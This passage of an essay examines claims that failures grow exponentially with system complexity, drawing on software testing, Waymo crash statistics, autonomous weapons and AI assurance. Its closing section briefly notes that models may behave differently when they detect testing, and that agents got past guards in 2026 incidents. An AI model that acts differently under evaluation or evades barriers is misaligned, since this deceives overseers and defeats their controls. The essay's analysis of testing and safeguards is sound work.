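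Examining a circuit's internal structure does not always make it practical to verify. Drechsler points out that there is no efficient method for circuits in general, and Li, Li and Xu (2026), in *Arisca*, still rank highly optimized multipliers among the hardest things to verify automatically, because the algebraic expressions can grow enormously during the proof. For an image classifier, engineers also have no specification against which to prove it correct, because nobody can define a wolf in terms of pixel values the way addition can be defined in one line.

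### From many cases to many failures

Marks says in a podcast transcript, Mind Matters News' *AI* (2022), that as complexity increases linearly, the ways things can go wrong increase exponentially. The unsigned notes to the original broadcast, Mind Matters' *Bad News for Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), also say that "potential problems" grow exponentially. An unsigned introduction to part of the same talk, Mind Matters' *Iron Law of Complexity*, says that adding things to a system multiplies "the chances of things going wrong".

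Haug and colleagues count all contingencies, good and bad together. They write that the number of undesirable ones "can be expected to commensurately increase", but they do not derive this expectation or measure any failure rate.

A count of failing cases may well be correct and still mean little, because it can grow without any new faults or more frequent failures. Suppose a washing machine fails only with heavy, very dirty loads, which are one of four combinations of weight and dirt. If the designers also distinguish cold rooms from warm ones, and the temperature makes no difference, the machine fails in two cases out of eight. The number of failing cases has doubled, but there is still only one fault to fix. If one load in fifty is heavy and very dirty, the owner still sees one failed wash in fifty.

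Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, tested all 26,256 configurations of JHipster, a program that generates web applications. This took 80 machines four nights, and 9,376 configurations (35.7 per cent) failed. Six faults accounted for 99.1 per cent of the failures. One of them, a missing dependency in a single template file, broke 3,519 configurations that combined a particular database with a particular build tool. Five of the faults involved only two options each and the other involved four, so a well-chosen sample of 126 configurations was enough to find all six. But JHipster's developers routinely tested 12 configurations and had found none of these faults, which supports Marks's warning that designers can easily miss cases.

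The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on devices from small household ones to supercomputers, has far too many configurations for such an exercise. Borges, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Linux Kernel Configurations at Scale*, report over 15,000 interdependent options. If these were all independent yes-or-no choices, there would be more than 10<sup>4,500</sup> configurations, though the dependencies rule many out. Halin and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 226 of more than 42,000 randomly configured kernels compiled without a warning. However, a warning does not mean that the kernel fails, and people do not usually choose configurations at random.

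Faults in the Linux kernel's code became rarer even as the kernel grew. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) groups functions by length and compares how often faults occur in the places where they could. In the worst group, the rate fell from 1.1 per cent in version 2.4.1 to 0.3 per cent in version 3.0. This rate measures mistakes in the code, not failures in use, but its fall shows that a system can become more complex while its fault rate drops.

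Dijkstra gives a better reason to worry about size. If each of a program's N parts is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p<sup>N</sup>. At p = 0.999, a program of 1,000 parts has a 37 per cent chance of having no faults, and one of 10,000 parts has about one chance in 22,000. This chance falls exponentially with size, while the expected number of faulty parts rises only in proportion to size, from 1 to 10. Haug and colleagues cannot make this argument with their model because they assume that all components work without flaw.

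There is no known published reply to the model, and no known attempt to measure how the share of unwanted contingencies changes as systems grow.

### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that parts are faultless and that the list of sensors and conditions is fixed. The list omits conditions nobody has thought of, and the formulas cannot give the number of these unknown unknowns, which are added to the matrix once they turn up. The exponential counts therefore cover only combinations of things the designers have already named. These include many cases that designers might overlook, but not the ones that would surprise even an expert.

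The matrix also gives every case a fixed result, a one or a zero, whereas an AI model may handle the same task well on one run and badly on the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of leading models' error comes from this kind of variation. The share grew the longer the models spent reasoning and acting, though this does not mean that they failed more often. Because results vary between runs, one successful test may not settle a case. Testers have to repeat it, so the matrix understates their work.

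The matrix comes from work on the no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. These theorems show that no search method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a designer who knows nothing about the problem has no reason to prefer one. In the theorems, every column of such a matrix is equally likely. On that assumption, the chance of getting a washing machine that works for every load would be 1 in 16, and the chance of getting a perfect machine with 20 sensors would be effectively zero.

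Haug and colleagues rightly reject the assumption that the columns of their matrix are equally likely. They also say that if designers really knew nothing, building anything complex would look nearly impossible. But without that assumption, we can't tell from the number of columns how likely a design is to fail.

In the Mind Matters News transcript, Marks observes that human beings are highly complex yet still seem to work well, and asks how this fits the theory. Haug answers that people have a creator with unlimited domain expertise, and he attributes their remaining weaknesses to design trade-offs and the biblical Fall. His answer implies that a designer who knows enough can make a very complex system reliable, so the number of contingencies alone does not determine whether a system is reliable.

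### What follows for artificial general intelligence

Haug and colleagues (2022) conclude that their analysis is "especially troubling" for AGI, because a general system has to be complex and will eventually have more contingencies than its designers can easily deal with. They describe how difficult the task is but do not prove that it is impossible. Marks goes further on the podcast, where he predicts that nobody will ever achieve AGI, but he bases this on creativity, sentience and understanding. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because no model we can build captures the behaviour of a system as complex as a human being.

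Even the milder claim applies to the AI that people already use as well as to AGI. A spam filter and a general-purpose assistant that each read 1,000 characters have the same 10<sup>2000</sup> possible input texts. A general system must work under more conditions, which adds to its count, but checking every case is already impossible for the spam filter. Its developers have to rely on something other than a complete test, as would the developers of AGI.

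Generality does weaken domain expertise, the paper's main remedy. A washing machine designer can learn a great deal about laundry, including which detergent makes the hardest test, but no designer of a general system knows every field in which people will use it, or which cases matter in each. Developers can bring in experts for each field, but only for the uses they foresee. This would give Marks a stronger argument than the exponential count, and it does not depend on the formula.

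## What testing can establish about vehicles, weapons and AI agents

If developers can't test every case that a complex system may meet, they have to choose which tests to run and how far to trust the results. In *The Case for Killer Robots*, Marks (2020) describes the land mine as a weapon that poses almost no such problem. A mine counts as autonomous because no human decides when it explodes, but it has one pressure sensor and does one thing. A weapon that can carry out many missions meets far more situations, and Marks concludes that AI weapons with narrow missions are easier to check before use.

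A weapon can pass its tests and still do terrible harm. In a Mind Matters interview, Robert J. Marks says the engineer's duty is to deliver AI that "does what it was designed to do and no more", and leaves the decision to use it to the commander. An anti-personnel mine meets that standard even when it explodes under a farmer ten years after the war. Most countries have joined the 1997 treaty against these mines because they explode under civilians as well as soldiers.

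For weapons that must do many things, Marks recommends loosely joined subtasks. His example is Aegis, the US Navy's system for tracking targets and guiding weapons to them. Haug and colleagues describe it as a collection of simpler radar, missile and other subsystems, which operators combine through rules called doctrines. When a ship arrives in a new area, the crew first checks whether anything there would trigger the doctrines in peacetime. Meanwhile, a hardware cutout called the Fire Inhibit System prevents any missile from launching. The check cleverly avoids part of the counting problem, because the crew tests in its actual surroundings and doesn't have to imagine all the others, but it covers only the conditions present at the time.

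Haug and colleagues credit Aegis with "a history of reliable performance", but they leave out the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Marks's main safeguard for weapons is to put a person in control, but people can misread a system that is working, as they did here, so tests of such a weapon have to include its crew.

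### Roads and battlefields

Marks calls a setting AI ergodic if past experience can forecast events not yet seen. Go is an example because its rules stay the same. Interstate highways also change so little that a car trained on them should still be useful there later, and nobody, except perhaps terrorists, is trying to make the car crash.

In war, the enemy looks for cases the designers did not test. Allied forces in the Second World War used inflatable and wooden tanks to fool German reconnaissance aircraft, and protesters in Hong Kong shone pocket lasers into facial recognition cameras. Whenever an enemy finds a weakness, the designers need a countermeasure, so the testing starts again. Marks also points out that wars in which to test a weapon are much scarcer than roads on which to test a car. Weapons developers have to make do with war games, field tests and simulations.

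Marks denies that roulette is AI ergodic, because earlier spins don't help anyone predict the next one. But a casino can use earlier spins to predict very accurately how often black will come up over a year. Safety testers need this second kind of prediction, because they have to know how many trips end in a crash, not which ones. Their estimate goes wrong when the mix of situations changes, as it does when an enemy deliberately changes it.

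### Why Marks wants the weapons built

Marks still wants the United States to develop lethal AI. He argues that Russia, China and Iran are pursuing the technology and that treaties are useful only "among the honorable". He also argues that better technology wins wars and deters attacks, citing the atomic bomb and Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles from space, which he credits with helping to end the Cold War. He adds that accurate weapons can spare civilians.

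Marks would keep a human in the loop wherever possible. But a drone swarm fighting another swarm may have to react within milliseconds, an enemy may jam the control signal, and radio hardly travels through water or wet rock. He thinks a weapon may have to act alone in such cases.

These arguments support having weapons that work, but they don't show that a particular weapon will. One of Marks's own examples is the German torpedo that steered towards engine noise and could turn back on the U-boat that had fired it. Crews began switching off their engines after firing, until engineers kept the sensor inactive for the first part of the run. Marks justifies full autonomy by citing speed, jamming and a live enemy, but these are also the conditions that testers find hardest to reproduce, and they leave nobody able to catch a mistake.

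Marks's case against treaties is too sweeping. He himself notes that the major powers have not used chemical weapons against each other since the First World War, although Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad did use them. A treaty on lethal AI might likewise restrain some states but not others.

### What a small number of tests can show

Testers can often find faults without testing every case. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions were enough to trigger most of the failures, and none required more than six. If a fault depends on two settings, testers will trigger it by trying every combination of values for those two, whatever the other settings are.

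With 20 two-level sensors, eight tests instead of about a million are enough to cover every combination of every pair:

1. In the first test, set all the sensors to 0.
2. In the other seven tests, set each sensor to 1 exactly four times, using a different group of four tests for each sensor.
3. For any two sensors, the first test gives the combination 0 and 0.
4. Two groups of four out of seven must overlap, which gives 1 and 1.
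5. The groups are different but equal in size, so each contains a test that the other lacks. This gives 1 and 0, and 0 and 1.

There are 35 ways to choose four tests out of seven, so the same eight tests could handle up to 35 sensors. The tests may miss a fault that depends on three or more settings, such as the JHipster fault that involved four options. The method also suits variables with a few distinct settings, like those on a washing machine, better than inputs such as photographs. Like Marks's matrix, it covers only variables that somebody has listed.

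Testers can instead use random sampling to estimate how often a system fails. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 tests in a row without a failure is 0.999<sup>3000</sup>, or just under 5 per cent. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

This calculation doesn't depend on the number of possible cases, so it works for both the spam filter and the washing machine. Similarly, an opinion poll needs about the same sample size in a large country as in a small one. Marks's large counts therefore don't show that reliability is hard to establish. But the tester does need a sample in which cases turn up as often as they will in use, and the system must stay the same after testing.

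### Standards of proof

Marks and Diaz accept that nobody can absolutely guarantee how a complex system will perform, and borrow two standards from the law. Where failure could be serious, as in a car crash, developers should show proper performance "beyond a reasonable doubt". For a spoken question to Amazon's Alexa, "a preponderance of evidence" is enough. They say someone still has to define these standards numerically.

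A tester must specify both how confident to be in the result and how often the system may fail. If "beyond a reasonable doubt" means 99 per cent confidence, 3,000 tests without a failure show a failure rate below about 1 in 650. If "a preponderance of evidence" means just over 50 per cent, the same tests show a rate below about 1 in 4,300. These legal standards set only the level of confidence, not the acceptable failure rate. A car that failed on one trip in 650 would be far too dangerous, even if the tester were certain of that rate.

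Marks and Diaz also suggest that active information might measure how much domain expertise a system contains. The idea comes from earlier work by Marks and Dembski on search. If a blind attempt succeeds with probability p and an informed one with probability q, the active information is log<sub>2</sub>(q/p) bits. For the washing machine, p is 1/16 if every column of the matrix is equally likely. An expert who succeeds half the time then contributes log<sub>2</sub>(8) = 3 bits.

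Calculating this requires already knowing q, the chance that the expert's design works, which is what the tests were supposed to establish. The measure is also a poor guide to reliability in complex systems. With 20 two-level sensors, p is 2<sup>−1,048,576</sup>, so an expert who succeeds 99 per cent of the time and one who succeeds half the time both score more than a million bits. Their scores differ by less than one bit.

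### Driverless cars against Marks's own standard

Marks expects that fully driverless cars will always kill some people. He suggests adopting them "when they kill significantly fewer people on average than human driven vehicles". In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving such a comparison would take. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

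By June 2026 Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reports 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. Crashes with any reported injury were 82 per cent less frequent, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, has provided an outside check. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways. Driverless car companies must report even tiny scrapes, so the researchers read the description of each incident and counted only those for which a reasonable person would have called the police.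 Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, and weighting the cities by Waymo's mileage gives almost the same result.

Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. It was 3 per cent higher in Austin, though that figure is based on just two crashes. Injury crashes were 81 per cent rarer overall, partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody in them.

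The apparent size of the advantage depends on the benchmark. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, while the IIHS team counts police reports from the whole urban area. But Waymo's own overall injury rate, 0.67, is still 55 per cent below the IIHS's lower benchmark for human drivers, 1.49.

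Marks's standard concerns deaths, for which there is less evidence. Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but at the human rate they would have expected only about one, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. At the same rate, 271 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, and Waymo would need to have had no more than one for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Still, crashes that kill people resemble crashes that injure them badly, so a 95 per cent fall in the combined figure makes fewer deaths very likely.

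In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and most other companies don't publish the mileage needed for a comparison. Haug and colleagues named unintended contingencies as a major obstacle to cars that can drive anywhere, and Waymo has not built such a car. It got its results by restricting where its cars go, which follows the same approach as Marks's advice to keep missions narrow.

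A good average also does not rule out an unusual case with serious consequences. In 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Waymo's rival Cruise, which dragged the pedestrian along the road. The crash helped end Cruise's driverless programme. Cars in a fleet also share software, so one bad update could cause the same failure in many of them at once, and the mileage from before the update could not be used to predict it.

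### Failures too rare to test for

As a rough rule, to show that a system fails less than once in a given number of trials, testers need three times that many trials without a failure. This is infeasible for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli (1993) made this point about software such as aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine more than 340,000 years.

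In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) conclude that testing alone is enough only for everyday risks. For greater risks, engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it. They think engineers cannot currently understand machine learning this well, because developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and cannot follow its inner workings in detail.

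They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can catch its errors. If a guard can stop a train whenever the AI does something unsafe, engineers need strong evidence about the guard but only weak evidence about the AI. Similarly, the Aegis cutout lets a crew be sure that no missile will launch, even if they don't know everything the doctrines might do.

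Guards are harder to build for a car, because a guard that prevents collisions has to detect other vehicles, which will probably require AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different kinds of guard so that they are less likely to fail in the same way. They also warn that many disasters, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, came largely from unexpected interactions between parts. This warning supports Marks's concern with combinations.

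### Language-model agents

A model that answers a billion requests and fails on one in a million will fail about a thousand times, yet 3,000 tests would probably reveal no failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a small sample of requests. For each request, they estimate the probability of a harmful response, even if the model has not yet given one. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the sample grows, and the researchers extend this trend to a much larger number of requests. Engineers use similar mathematics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels.

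The method predicted behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry across up to a thousand times as many requests as the sample contained. It uses more information from each test than a count of passes and failures, because it also takes near misses into account. But it assumes that later requests will resemble earlier ones. A user trying to make the model misbehave is like Marks's enemy in war, and after finding a request that works, can send it repeatedly.

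Agents are even harder to sample, because their actions lead them into situations that testers did not include in the sample. Models may also act differently if they detect that they are being tested, and testers could then draw the wrong conclusion about real use even from a large sample.

Guards can also help here, since an agent without a system's password cannot simply log in. But such barriers failed in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026, so developers who rely on a guard also have to test it against an agent that is trying to get past it.
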